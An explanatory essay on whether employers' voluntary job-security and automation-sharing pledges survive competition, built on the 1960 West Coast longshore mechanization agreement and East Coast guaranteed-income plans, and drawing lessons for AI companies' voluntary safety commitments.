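# Do employers' voluntary job-security and automation-sharing pledges survive competition, and what does this imply for AI companies' safety commitments?

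## What the pledges promise and how competition tests them

A job-security pledge is an employer's public promise not to lay workers off, or to do so only under stated conditions. An automation-sharing pledge is a promise to give workers part of what the employer gains when machines take over their work, for instance as guaranteed pay or an early pension. American employers have made such promises since the 1890s. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now make similar promises to withhold a model, or to stop training one, until adequate safeguards are in place. In each case, a company publicly promises to forgo something profitable, and the promise is vulnerable because rivals may not do the same.

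Whether voluntary pledges survive competition matters for AI governance because much of the restraint on the leading companies began as their own promises. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, described the usual form. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, such as talking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must have certain safeguards ready, and it will delay release or development until it does. By September 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each published a set of such rules, known as a frontier safety framework. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), then included a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic has since dropped this pause commitment. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments and is married to Anthropic's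 president, did not expect promises alone to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He valued them mainly as prototypes for regulation.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories said something similar in July 2026, when they signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). They acknowledged that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

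*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this predicament. Two firms advance a technology, and each advance raises the chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. While the risk is small relative to the profits, each firm continues regardless of what the other does. Once the risk is large, each would stop if and only if the other stopped too. If a firm takes long enough to find out that its rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first loses its position without ending the danger.

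Employers have a much longer record. *The History of Guaranteed Wages and Employment* (Seastone, 1955) notes that the wallpaper industry modified an early guarantee many times before discontinuing it in 1930. In 1923, the soap maker Procter & Gamble began guaranteeing 48 weeks of work a year to workers with two years' service, the magazine Time reported. By the early 1950s, more than 200 American plans were in operation, most of them sponsored by management, according to Time's *Labor's 1954 Battle Cry*. They were still unusual. *Guaranteed Employment and Wage Plans* (Nix, 1950), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, reported guarantees in only 123 of 2,126 union agreements, most of them weekly.

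This record has a selection problem because employers tended to promise job security where it cost them little. Most of the plans were in consumer goods, where sales are fairly steady, and *Time* observed that the companies had to stabilize employment before they could guarantee it. A pledge that lasts through twenty calm years is therefore weak evidence about how pledges fare under competition. The informative cases are those where keeping the promise became expensive.

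### Three forms of pledge

The pledges vary in how voluntary they are. Some are a company's own policy, some are terms of a negotiated contract, and some are customs backed by law.

The word "voluntary" best fits a company's own policy, since nobody compels the company to announce it and the company can usually take it back. In 1986 Pacific Bell, a California telephone company, promised its managers reassignment and retraining if their jobs disappeared. It would maintain the policy so long as no change would "materially affect Pacific Bell's business plan achievement". This was an escape clause, which lets a company reduce or suspend a pledge under stated conditions. Pacific Bell assured its managers that the clause was not an "easy out" and that it referred to serious financial trouble. In January 1990 the chief executive warned that the policy might not last. In October 1991 the company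 announced that it would end the policy the following April, because it needed more flexibility to compete.

Managers sued, and Pacific Bell won even though it chose not to argue that the condition in its escape clause had occurred. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that an employer must follow such a policy while it is in force, but may end it after a reasonable time, on reasonable notice and without interfering with vested benefits such as pensions. The majority thought the condition was too vague to set how long the promise lasted. Chief Justice Ronald George, dissenting, objected that employers make these promises to keep staff in good times, and that the ruling let them withdraw the promises in a downturn, exactly when employees would expect to rely on them. The rule gives employees little legal protection beyond notice, and courts in most of the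 other states that had faced the question also sided with the employer.

An employer enters a negotiated contract voluntarily, though it may do so under threat of a strike. The contract then binds the employer until it expires. Most of the agreements that Nix examined ran for one year and some for two, so their guarantees could protect workers through a slack season but were unlikely to last through a depression. Contracts also depend heavily on trust. The agreement between General Motors and the United Auto Workers once ran to 1,700 pages and still had important gaps, which informal understandings covered.

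Lifetime employment in Japan is the main example of a custom backed by law. A large company there may never have written down a promise, but it cannot cancel the custom by giving notice because courts restrict dismissals. This is the least voluntary form of pledge. Frontier safety frameworks began as companies' own policies, so they most resemble Pacific Bell's promise. Comparing them with the contracts and customs shows how much outside enforcement adds.

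### When a promise enforces itself

When no court will enforce a pledge, the company needs its own reason to keep it. Economists use the term relational contract for an informal agreement that rests on the value of future dealings. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) explain in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* that the future relationship must be valuable enough that neither side wishes to renege. A promise that meets this condition is self-enforcing, because its maker would lose more in future trust by breaking it than it would gain now.

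Employers can benefit a lot from their workers' trust. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) gives the example of Toyota, where managers ask assembly workers to suggest improvements, including ones that might make their own jobs redundant. Workers who expect layoffs to follow will keep their ideas to themselves. Job security also lowers turnover, which saves on hiring and training.

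The condition fits on one line. A company keeps its pledge if

g ≤ p + dv/(1 − d)

Here g is what the company gains now by breaking the pledge, p is any penalty it would pay, v is the yearly value of being trusted, and d is the weight the company puts on next year relative to this one. The last term, dv/(1 − d), is the value today of being trusted in all future years, which is the sum of dv for next year, d²v for the year after, and so on.

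If a company faces no penalty (p = 0), gains 10 a year from being trusted (v = 10) and values next year's gains at 0.9 of this year's (d = 0.9), the right side is 0.9 × 10/0.1, or 90. The company will keep its pledge if breaking it would gain 60, but will break it for a gain of 120. If a shock then lowers d to 0.8, the right side drops to 0.8 × 10/0.2, or 40, and the company will break its pledge even for a gain of 60.

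That second result matters most for competition, because d reflects both the company's patience and the chance that it will still exist next year to benefit from its reputation. Suppose the company values a dollar next year at 95 cents today and has a 95 percent chance of surviving the year. Then d is about 0.9. If the chance of survival falls to 90 percent, d falls to about 0.855 and the right side to about 59, so the company takes the 60 even though layoffs are no more profitable than before.

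A penalty for breaking the pledge makes it easier to sustain. With d back at 0.9 and a gain of 120 from breaking the pledge, a penalty of 30 raises the right side to 120, just enough to restore the pledge. A contract or statute can impose such a penalty. After *Asmus*, a Californian company that ends its own policy faces almost no penalty, provided it gives notice.

Gibbons and Henderson state the same condition, without the penalty, using an interest rate r. Cooperation holds if r < (C − P)/(D − C), where C is the yearly payoff from cooperating, D is the payoff from defecting in a single year, and P is the yearly payoff after trust is lost. Here D − C corresponds to g, C − P to v, and 1/r to d/(1 − d).

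The evidence they collect fits the theory, though the most direct tests don't involve employers. In laboratory games, Dal Bó found that people cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue, which amounts to a higher d. Guriev and colleagues studied governments that had let foreign companies invest in oil and could later seize the assets. They counted 98 nationalizations in 42 countries between 1960 and 2006, and found that nationalization was more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions weak, that is, when g was large and governments had little to lose by breaking their word.

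The formula assumes that everyone knows what would count as breaking the promise, but workers may not. Gibbons and Henderson call this the problem of clarity and think it may be as great an obstacle as credibility. When a company does something its workers did not expect, the workers have to decide whether they misunderstood the promise or the company is cheating, and v depends on what they decide.

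### Temporary and permanent shocks

A competitive shock is a change in rivals, technology, demand or ownership that sharply raises the cost of keeping a pledge. How long the change lasts matters a great deal.

Suppose that the company in the example has more workers than it needs, and that keeping them costs 15 a year. In a one-year slump, breaking the pledge would save 15 but lose future trust worth 90, so the company keeps its word. If a new machine has made those workers permanently unnecessary, breaking the pledge saves 15 this year and every year after. At d = 0.9 those savings are worth 150 today, more than the trust, so the company breaks the pledge. It would keep the pledge if it expected the losses to last eight years, but not if it expected nine. Managers seldom know at first whether a shock is temporary or permanent. Many will treat a permanent one as temporary for a while, so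 a pledge can last several years into a decline that will eventually end it.

Gibbons and Henderson use a relational-contract model to show that two parties may sensibly cooperate even though both know from the start that a permanent change in the payoffs would end the arrangement. An employer that drops its pledge after such a change may therefore have meant it when it made it. The workers still lose their jobs, and anyone deciding how much to rely on a pledge learns less from knowing whether the employer is sincere than from knowing whether the pledge would survive such a change.

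### Kept, narrowed, replaced, abandoned

Each pledge has one of four outcomes. It is kept if its terms are unchanged after the shock, narrowed if it then covers fewer people or situations, replaced if the company substitutes a different promise, and abandoned if the company drops it and offers nothing equivalent. Pacific Bell's pledge counts as replaced, though most people would have preferred the original job guarantee. Under the new scheme, managers whose positions the company eliminated had 60 days to find another post there, or could leave with severance benefits if they signed away their legal claims.

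An employer that narrows its pledge is not necessarily on the way to abandoning it. In one of the models that Gibbons and Henderson describe, the gain from cheating fluctuates, and the parties do best by cooperating fully when it is low and partially when it is high. They cite work by Rotemberg and Saloner on price-fixing firms, whose profit margins shrank in booms, when undercutting the others was most profitable, and then recovered. By the same reasoning, an employer that protects only its long-serving workers in a bad year may be preserving as much of the promise as it can credibly keep, and one can judge this by whether it restores the rest afterwards.

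The harder cases are pledges whose wording stays the same while the protection they offer shrinks. A company can cut jobs without layoffs by paying people to resign, and IBM relied on such buyouts before its no-layoff practice ended in 1993. Attrition, which means not replacing people who retire, resign or die, also cuts jobs, but more slowly. Neither method breaks a no-layoff promise as long as anyone who wants to stay can stay. But if an employer lets it be known that people who refuse a buyout may lose their jobs anyway, the pledge protects them less, even if its wording hasn't changed.

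Another method is to exclude some workers, and employers often did this from the beginning. One agreement in Nix's collection guaranteed a full year's work only to employees with ten years' seniority. Another fixed the number of "permanent employees" it covered at 500. An employer with rules like these can keep the exact terms of its guarantee while moving work to people it doesn't cover.

Whether an employer can redefine a pledge depends on who decides what its words mean. One employer in the same collection guaranteed 1,920 hours of work if sales stayed above 80 percent of the previous year's average, a figure that a union could check. A stockyard company guaranteed 40 hours a week except when it judged business too slack. Nix remarked that some broad escape clauses "virtually invalidate the employment guarantee", and the stockyard's clause comes close to doing so. Baker and colleagues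 describe a related maneuver between firms, which they trace to the economist Benjamin Klein. After a shock, one side breaks the informal understanding by insisting on the exact terms of the written contract.

Escape clauses in AI pledges can raise a more serious version of the same difficulty. Karnofsky suggested that a company might reserve the right to stop following its commitments if a developer that did not follow them came close to building more capable models. This is a competitor-contingent commitment, which applies only if rivals take, or fail to take, stated actions. It protects a careful company from losing ground to a careless one. But applying the clause depends on estimating what a rival has in its laboratory, and the company making the estimate stands to gain from it. Outsiders can check such an estimate far less easily than a sales figure.

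## The West Coast dock agreement of 1960

In October 1960, employers on the US West Coast docks agreed to pay longshoremen, the workers who load and unload ships, in return for the freedom to bring in machines and use smaller crews. The Pacific Maritime Association (PMA) negotiated for the employers with the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) and its president, Harry Bridges. Their Mechanization and Modernization Agreement is one of the harder tests of an automation-sharing pledge, because shipping containers spread along the coast soon afterwards. By 1977 the ports were handling almost three times as much cargo as in 1960, with half the labor hours.

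### What the union sold

During the 1930s, longshoremen struck repeatedly for rules that limited how hard they worked and kept more of them employed. For many goods, a crane's sling load could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Longshoremen had to move cargo that arrived on a pallet onto another pallet before loading it aboard. Each hatch customarily had eight men in the hold, with four loading while the other four rested.

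By 1957, the union's leaders had decided to let employers buy these rules out. According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), they did so because dock labor cost so much that coastal cargo was moving to trucks and trains, and because they feared that the government would impose worse terms if they resisted all change. In an interim contract in 1959, the employers agreed to put $1.5 million into a fund and to keep the fully registered workforce at its 1958 level, less attrition, while the two sides negotiated a lasting agreement (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Wage Chronology*, 1966).

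The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the lasting version, kept the 2,100-pound limit only where crews still worked as they had when the union negotiated the limit. Longshoremen would no longer rehandle cargo unless an employer told them to. The minimum crew in the hold fell from eight men to four, plus two more to unload cargo by hand or four more to load it. If the union disputed the crew size for a new method, employers could use their own figure, and the men had to keep working, until the contract's grievance procedure settled the dispute.

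In return, the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. With the $1.5 million already in the fund, the total came to $29 million. The yearly sum was about 5 percent of what the employers spent on longshore labor in 1960. Part of the money went to retirement benefits. A longshoreman with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 when he retired, and the union and the PMA could jointly order early retirements. The fund also guaranteed the remaining men a weekly income, which the two sides set at 35 hours' pay. The settlement also prohibited layoffs resulting from automation.

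All this applied only to "present fully registered" men, known as A men. Anyone who joined the industry later or worked as a casual had no claim on the fund.

The agreement also let employers withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund, without ever making up the money, if longshoremen stopped work in violation of its terms or the union defied an arbitrator. That was almost exactly the fund's daily income, since $5 million spread over 366 days is $13,661. The memorandum set no matching penalty for an employer who broke the terms, although the union could take a complaint to arbitration.

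### How the guarantee could shrink

One of two escape clauses limited the income guarantee to work that men lost because of the new machines and methods, and excluded "a drop in tonnage due to a decline in economic activity". The two causes can be hard to tell apart, since a port may lose trade and install a crane in the same year. Still, the clause was less open to abuse than the one Nix found at a stockyard company, where the employer alone judged whether business was slack, because on the docks an arbitrator could decide a disputed case.

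The other clause capped what the employers had to pay. If the yearly payments did not cover everything promised, "the guarantees and benefits shall be reduced proportionately". The employers had committed only to a sum of money, so the dockworkers bore the risk that it would not be enough.

Keesling reports that $3 million of the yearly $5 million was for retirement and death benefits and $2 million was for the guarantee. At the 1960 basic wage of $2.82 an hour, $2 million would have provided 35 hours' pay a week for a year to about 390 men without work. Roughly 10,000 men qualified. The guarantee could have supported the men at a few quiet ports through a bad year, but a collapse in work along the whole coast would have exhausted the money almost at once.

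### The boom years and the 1966 renewal

Longshore work grew over the agreement's first term, from 23.8 million hours in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966, despite a dip to 21.2 million in 1962. Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, credits much of the boom to the Vietnam War, an explanation that best fits the last two years, when hours rose fastest. Average working hours never fell below the guaranteed 35 a week, according to Keesling. By June 1966 the unspent guarantee money had reached $13 million, and the union decided to share it out. That December, 8,726 A men received about $1,223 each, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). The rest presumably went to the dock clerks, whom the fund also covered.

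The employers kept their pledge for the first six years, but they paid only the contributions they had agreed to, and nobody needed the guarantee. Those years therefore provide little evidence about whether the employers would have honored the guarantee if workers had needed it.

There had not been much automation to share, either. Keesling cites estimates by Paul Hartman, who wrote a book on the agreement, that productivity rose about 20 percent by 1963 and 32 percent by 1964. Hartman thought the most important cause was the end of the old work rules. Many longshoremen felt they were just lifting more, and called the heavier slings "Bridges loads". In 1963 Bridges began demanding that the employers mechanize faster to ease the strain on his members. The shipping lines were reluctant to spend the money, and in June 1965 an arbitrator ordered them to supply more forklifts and winches. Air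 Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023) recounts this reversal, drawing on Marc Levinson's history of the container.

The two sides renewed the agreement in July 1966 for another five years. The retirement payment rose to $13,000 for men who left at 62 with 25 years' service. A man who stayed on after qualifying lost $83.33 of that payment for each extra month, up to $3,000. The employers' contribution rose to $6.9 million a year. The renewed agreement dropped the income guarantee, and in Keesling's words "no one was guaranteed a job".

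This counts as a replaced pledge, because the employers had promised an income to men who stayed and now promised a bigger payment to men who left. They do not seem to have forced the exchange. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of the union's main opening demands includes a $15,000 retirement payment and crew rules to spread the work, but no income guarantee. The guarantee had paid out next to nothing in six years, so it probably looked like a waste of money.

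The voters' ages also affected how they saw the contract. Boyden points out in *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* that the register had been closed to newcomers since 1948, so by the late 1950s many A men were nearing retirement. For them, $13,000 in hand was worth more than insurance against a slump in the 1970s. Younger men had reason to see it differently. Weir (1967) reports in *B Men and Automation* that four of the larger ports (Wilmington in Los Angeles, Portland, Seattle and Tacoma) rejected the contract, and that 42 percent of the union's longshoremen voted against it.

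### Containers and the 1971 strike

A container is packed once, often at a factory, and a crane lifts it whole on and off the ship. West Coast ports handled 494,000 tons of containerized cargo in 1960 and 8.7 million tons in 1970. These figures come from a 1979 book by Lincoln Fairley, the ILWU's research director until 1967, as summarized in Air Freight News.

Between 1969 and 1970, longshore hours fell by 19 percent, from 24.3 million to 19.7 million, while cargo held steady at just under 40 million tons, so a fall in trade cannot explain the lost hours. The 1960 guarantee had covered this kind of loss, but the men had given it up four years before.

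The retirement fund ran short at the same time. The employers' contributions for the five years came to $34.5 million, which would have covered about 2,650 payments of $13,000 if the fund had paid for nothing else. By July 1970 it was clear that the money would run out within a year. The trustees held back death and disability claims until they knew how much was left to divide, and men who wanted the retirement payment had to commit to leaving by July 1971. When the fund closed that month, the union estimated that it was $890,000 short. The employers agreed in 1972 to make up the difference, according to the bureau's 1974 supplement to its *Wage Chronology*. The retirement pledge therefore only narrowly counts as "kept", because widows and disabled men had faced the proportionate cuts described in the 1960 text for more than a year.

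On July 1, 1971, the union closed the coast's ports in its first coastwide strike in 23 years. Three days earlier, the employers had offered A men a guarantee of 35 hours a week (Pacific Maritime Association, 2025). The union wanted 40 hours for A men and 35 for B men, the probationary workers who ranked below them. It also wanted its members to pack and unpack containers, work that was going to warehouses staffed by members of the Teamsters union.

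Another quarrel concerned "steady men", the skilled machine operators whom employers had begun to hire full-time. Since the 1934 strike, longshoremen had instead taken turns at jobs through the union's hiring hall. Boyden reports that steady men worked long hours at high pay while most of the others were down to three days a week. An average can obscure much of this difference, which is one reason the men wanted a guarantee for each worker.

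The hardest question was how much money would back the guarantee. Keesling reports that the PMA wanted a ceiling of $6 million a year and the union refused any ceiling. President Nixon obtained an injunction in October that sent the men back to work for 80 days. The strike resumed in January after the two sides failed to agree on the amount.

The strike ended in February 1972, after 134 days of stoppage. A men were now guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18, but the employers would contribute no more than $5.2 million a year. At the basic wage from that July, this would have paid the full guarantee for about 545 A men with no work, out of roughly 15,000 workers. The union had won one more guaranteed hour a week for A men than the employers had offered before the strike, and a new guarantee for B men, but it had lost the dispute over the cap on contributions.

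The Pay Board, the federal body that enforced Nixon's wage controls, made the bargain worse for the longshoremen. It cut the first year's raise from 72 cents an hour to 42, which was less than the 50 cents the employers had offered before the strike. It also limited the first-year cost of the guarantee to 9.9 cents an hour. For the hours longshoremen worked in 1972, that came to well under half of the $5.2 million. If the guarantee cost more, the employers could take the excess out of the next year's raise. Longshoremen did not recover the lost 30 cents until June 1974, after the controls had expired.

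Boyden calls the contract "hopelessly inadequate" and blames Bridges. The union had no strike fund, its members kept loading military cargo, and Canadian longshoremen handled goods that shippers had diverted from American ports. *Mechanizing the Waterfront* (2024) makes the broader criticism that the strike did little to settle who would control the pace of mechanization. Both criticisms are fair about control. On income, however, the men recovered what they had lost in 1966, and on better terms in one respect. The bureau's summary of the 1972 plan mentions no exclusion for a fall in trade. An idle man no longer had to show that a machine had taken his work, because the employers now relied on the ceiling alone to limit their costs.

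### What the courts struck down

The 1972 contract also included terms meant to keep container work with ILWU members. If anyone else packed or unpacked a container within 50 miles of a port, the employers would usually owe a tax of $1 per long ton (2,240 pounds) of its cargo. The tax resembled the royalties that East Coast dockworkers already received on containers. The money would go first toward the pay guarantee, and any surplus toward pensions. Other clauses reserved container work in the port zone for ILWU members and restricted the employers from subcontracting it.

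Freight forwarders, which combine small shipments into full containers, objected. Several of them used Teamsters, and they complained to the National Labor Relations Board that the tax was an illegal attempt to stop shipping lines from doing business with them. On May 16, 1972, one day after the union and the PMA announced that the contract was taking effect, a federal judge ruled against the tax, the port-zone rule and the subcontracting ban. The two sides fell back on a 1969 rule that allowed a container aboard only if it had come fully loaded from a factory or ILWU members had packed it. In mid-June a federal judge ruled against that too.

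The work-preservation promise lasted about four months after the settlement. It ended by court order, not because the employers reneged, as the courts would not let them promise work that other companies' employees were doing. The employers offered no equivalent. The pay guarantee survived the same rulings because the employers had committed to fund it with up to $5.2 million of their own money, whether or not the tax raised anything.

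### The 1973 contract

In June 1973 the employers promised not to reduce the registered workforce during the two-year contract except through normal attrition, unless the union agreed that unusual circumstances required it. Of their promises, this one most resembles a no-layoff pledge. They also raised their contribution to the pay guarantee to $6 million a year.

The same contract applied the ceiling weekly, limiting payments under the guarantee to one fifty-second of the annual sum, or $115,385. If a week's claims came to $150,000, every payment shrank to 77 percent, and an A man with no work received about 28 hours' pay instead of 36. Every 13 weeks, money left over from weeks with lower claims went to the men whose payments had shrunk, and then to B men, whose guarantee could rise to 24 hours. If the union broke the contract, the employers could withhold a full week's $115,385.

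This version was tested when longshore hours fell by 23 percent between 1973 and 1975 and cargo fell by 13 percent in 1975 alone. In the contract they signed that summer, the employers raised their maximum contribution to $10 million for the first year and $9 million for each of the next two, although they could have tried to shed men or let the ceiling cut payments to very little. Fairley wrote in 1979 that "no one has been laid off". The number of longshoremen, clerks and foremen had fallen by 31 percent, from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, but this was because men retired, died or left.

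Judged by the four outcomes, the employers kept the 1973 pledge and increased its funding. They had an interest in doing so because each hour of labor moved more cargo every year and a strike could shut the whole coast. Even at its new maximum, the guarantee would cost them $10 million a year, compared with the roughly $149 million they spent on longshore labor in 1975.

### Who gained

Keesling's figures on how much the work changed come from the PMA and count each ton of dry bulk cargo, such as grain, as a fifth of a ton.

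| Year | Cargo (million tons) | Labor (million hours) | Tons per hour | Labor cost per hour | Labor cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
| 1969 | 39.7 | 24.3 | 1.63 | $6.49 | $3.97 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
| 1973 | 46.1 | 15.7 | 2.93 | $9.76 | $3.33 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

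Employers and the remaining longshoremen both did well. Adjusted for inflation, employers' hourly labor costs rose by over 80 percent between 1960 and 1977, but their labor cost per ton fell by about two-thirds. Fairley reports that A men's average annual earnings rose from $8,626 in 1970 to $16,410 in 1977, a gain of about a fifth after inflation, even though they worked somewhat fewer hours.

The employers' share of the gains was much larger. Keesling estimates that they saved about $4.1 billion in labor costs from 1960 to 1977. The estimate compares the hours worked each year with the hours that year's cargo would have needed at 1960 productivity, and prices the difference at that year's labor cost. In 1977 the cargo would have needed 67.5 million hours instead of 12.0 million, a saving of about $860 million. The estimate overstates the gain because it leaves out what the employers spent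 on cranes and container ships, and because much of the cargo might never have come at the old cost.

Estimates for the first agreement are lower. Carlsson puts the industry's savings from 1960 to 1966 at about $200 million, and Keesling cites an estimated net gain of $120 million. The dockworkers' $29 million was about a seventh of Carlsson's figure. They had given up the work rules for a fixed sum before anyone knew how much the employers would save, so nearly all of the unexpected gain went to the employers.

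It is hard to say whether the union could have got more by resisting. Boyden thinks it could have, and notes that on the East and Gulf coasts, where dockworkers struck six times in the same period, 18 men still did work that took 12 on the West Coast. But by Fairley's figures, the number of registered ILWU men fell by 10 percent from 1960 to 1970, while the number of East and Gulf Coast longshoremen fell by 35 percent. However, West Coast ports gained a great deal of Asian trade in those years, which would have protected jobs under almost any contract.

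### B men and casuals

The most serious criticism is that the pledge left some men out. A men chose their jobs first, B men took what remained, and casuals, hired by the day, came last. Weir, writing in a socialist journal in 1967, argued that B men and casuals therefore did most of the heavy work deep in the holds. B men paid union dues but could not vote. The employers' payments depended on the tonnage that everyone moved, but only the older A men could draw on the fund. Weir estimated that they moved little more than half of the cargo. Weir also cites a union bulletin that recorded a 20 percent rise in the accident rate in the agreement's first year.

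In 1963 the union and the employers expelled 82 B men from the docks. Weir says they held the hearings in secret and did not disclose the charges, and that more than 80 percent of the men were Black. Lim's *Battles of the 'B' Longshoremen* describes the 17-year legal fight that followed against both the union and the employers.

The plan's defenders replied that critics counted only its harms. *The West Coast Longshore Contract*, a reply in Dissent to the writer Harvey Swados, objected that his readers would never learn what benefits longshoremen had received. Fairley conceded a setback but called it temporary, and judged that by 1979 West Coast longshoremen had "a unique degree of lifetime security". Hartman's estimates partly support the defenders. If most of the early gains came from ending rules under which half a crew sat idle, at least part of the increase came from putting idle men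 to work rather than driving working men harder.

None of this fully answers Weir's criticism. Fairley's claim that nobody was laid off holds for the A men, but the 82 still lost their jobs, and casuals had no regular jobs, so their loss of work did not count as layoffs. The defenders' better argument is that B status did not have to be permanent. Many B men became A men during the 1960s, and after 1972 those who remained had their own guarantee, at half the A men's hours. Even so, employers could keep their promises to A men more cheaply because casuals and B men lost work first in a quiet week, long before anyone drew on the guarantee.

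### Automation since 2008

The basic bargain has lasted. Employers may mechanize, and registered men keep a claim to income, but the two sides still dispute the details. In the fall of 2002 a labor dispute closed the West Coast ports for ten days, and on November 1 the two sides reached a tentative agreement on labor-saving technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Huge Stakes in Port Talks*. The ILWU went further in the contract that began in 2008, accepting new technology at the terminals, subject to conditions, as FreightWaves' *Automated terminals remain deep-seated fear for ILWU* reports. Employers have had the right to automate ever since.

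They have used it, and they trace it to 1960. In a March 2019 appeal over the Pier 400 terminal in Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) set out the contract terms governing the terminal and presented the 1960 agreement as a landmark in a long tradition of modernization.

The 1972 pay guarantee is also still in force, whereas the 1960 guarantee disappeared in the first contract renewal. The union that backed the later guarantee had already lost one and understood its value.

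## Guaranteed pay on the US East Coast and jobs for life in British ports

When containers arrived, New York's dock employers guaranteed their regular men a yearly income. British dockers had a stronger guarantee, because the law made it almost impossible for employers to dismiss them. One contract covered every major port on the West Coast, but the New York and British guarantees did not bind all competing ports. Shipping lines could avoid New York's costs by using Baltimore, or London's by using Felixstowe.

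### New York's guaranteed annual income

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. In the 1950s it bargained port by port, but its contract with the New York Shipping Association, which represented that port's employers, usually set the pattern as far south as Virginia. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972), ILA members refused in 1958 to handle containers that outsiders had packed, and the employers' association assured an arbitrator that containers would eliminate no jobs during the contract, which had less than a year left.

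In November 1960 an arbitration board ordered New York's employers to pay a container royalty, a levy meant to compensate longshoremen for lost work. It ranged from 35 cents to $1 a ton, depending on how much of a ship's capacity was fitted for containers. Employers in Baltimore and Boston accepted the principle but never settled the details with the union. The contracts in Philadelphia and Hampton Roads, Virginia, had no royalty fund.

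In 1962 New York's employers also asked to replace the standard 20-man gang with gangs of 8 to 16. The union refused, and a 39-day strike ended only when both sides agreed to let the US Department of Labor study the work. David Stowe, who directed the study, summarized it in *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement* (1966). Eight men of each gang worked in the hold, four on deck and eight on the dock. The whole gang was busy only when men had to sort incoming cargo on the dock. At other times two men were enough on the dock, and the other six had nothing to do at piers where the rules forbade moving them.

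In the settlement that followed, the ILA accepted gangs of 18 men from April 1966 and 17 from October 1967. It gave up "frozen details", specialized jobs that employers had to fill whether or not there was work. At some piers, a single automobile had required its own checker, who was paid for eight hours. The union also let 250 hatch checkers' jobs disappear through attrition.

In return, employers promised a Guaranteed Annual Income of 1,600 hours' pay to every man they had paid for at least 700 hours the year before. The union's members voted the deal down in January 1965 and went on strike, then accepted it within three weeks, after their leaders had explained it. Theodore Kheel, one of the mediators, called it "one of the great triumphs of collective bargaining" in his reply to Stowe.

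From October 1966 the basic wage was $3.54 an hour, which made the guarantee worth $5,664. A man who found only 1,000 hours of work could collect another $2,124, minus any holiday pay, vacation pay and unemployment benefit he received. He lost eight hours of the guarantee, or about $28, for each day he refused work or failed to report.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics mentions no ceiling on employers' payments, whereas on the West Coast the men's payments shrank when the fund ran short. New York's employers therefore took on more of the risk. They could afford to because the port had already shed most of its casual workers. From 1953 a public body, the Waterfront Commission, kept a register of dockworkers and removed men who seldom worked. The workforce fell from 51,282 in 1951–52 to 27,134 ten years later, while by Stowe's percentages the number working at least 1,600 hours rose slightly,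 from about 13,500 to 15,000. In Charleston, Jacksonville, Mobile and Galveston, more than three-quarters of the men were still casuals, so employers offering a similar guarantee would have had to pay thousands of occasional workers or first decide whom to exclude.

### Who paid, and where the cargo went

In the 1968 negotiations, New York's employers offered to raise the guarantee to 2,080 hours a year, or 40 hours a week, and the increase took effect in April 1969. A man with no work could then cost them $8,320 a year at the basic wage. Containers did put many men out of work, and Mahoney, a federal appeals judge, later described the plan as a response to the "widespread unemployment" that came with them.

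The employers had to divide this cost among themselves. If each paid by the hour of labor it used, lines with old-fashioned ships would pay the most. A container line would pay little, even though its ships were the reason dockworkers stood idle. The hourly rate would also have to rise as hours fell. A levy on tonnage would charge the container line more. The D.C. Circuit, in *New York Shipping Association Inc v. Federal Maritime Commission*, recounts that the association adopted a compromise based on both hours and weight after the union warned of a second strike. In 1972 the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping, found that the compromise overcharged the lines serving Puerto Rico.

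Any such levy can drive away the cargo it is charged on. If a port must raise $20 million from 10 million tons, it charges $2 a ton. If a fifth of the cargo leaves, the charge rises to $2.50, which gives the remaining shippers more reason to leave too.

Rival ports had lighter guarantees. Philadelphia's began at 1,300 hours and reached 1,800 in 1969. Baltimore's started at 1,800 that October. Hampton Roads started at 1,600 and rose to 1,700 a year later. Employers outside New York had said they could not afford its terms. Those in Philadelphia and Boston argued that more automation would have to pay for better benefits. Boston eventually accepted 2,080 hours but excluded anyone hired after October 1, 1968.

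Even so, it is hard to find evidence that the guarantee itself moved much cargo. In December 1968 the ILA rejected a tentative deal mainly because it feared that freight forwarders elsewhere would send containers through New York, taking work from ports with weaker guarantees. But New York already had container facilities, while Philadelphia did not open its own until the following April. A 1979 report to the Virginia General Assembly said that Charleston and Baltimore had "siphoned off" general cargo from Virginia's ports. Baltimore's guarantee had been higher than Virginia's when both began, so a cheaper guarantee cannot explain the loss to Baltimore. The report attributed Virginia's losses to poor financing, weak marketing and wasteful rivalry among the state's own ports.

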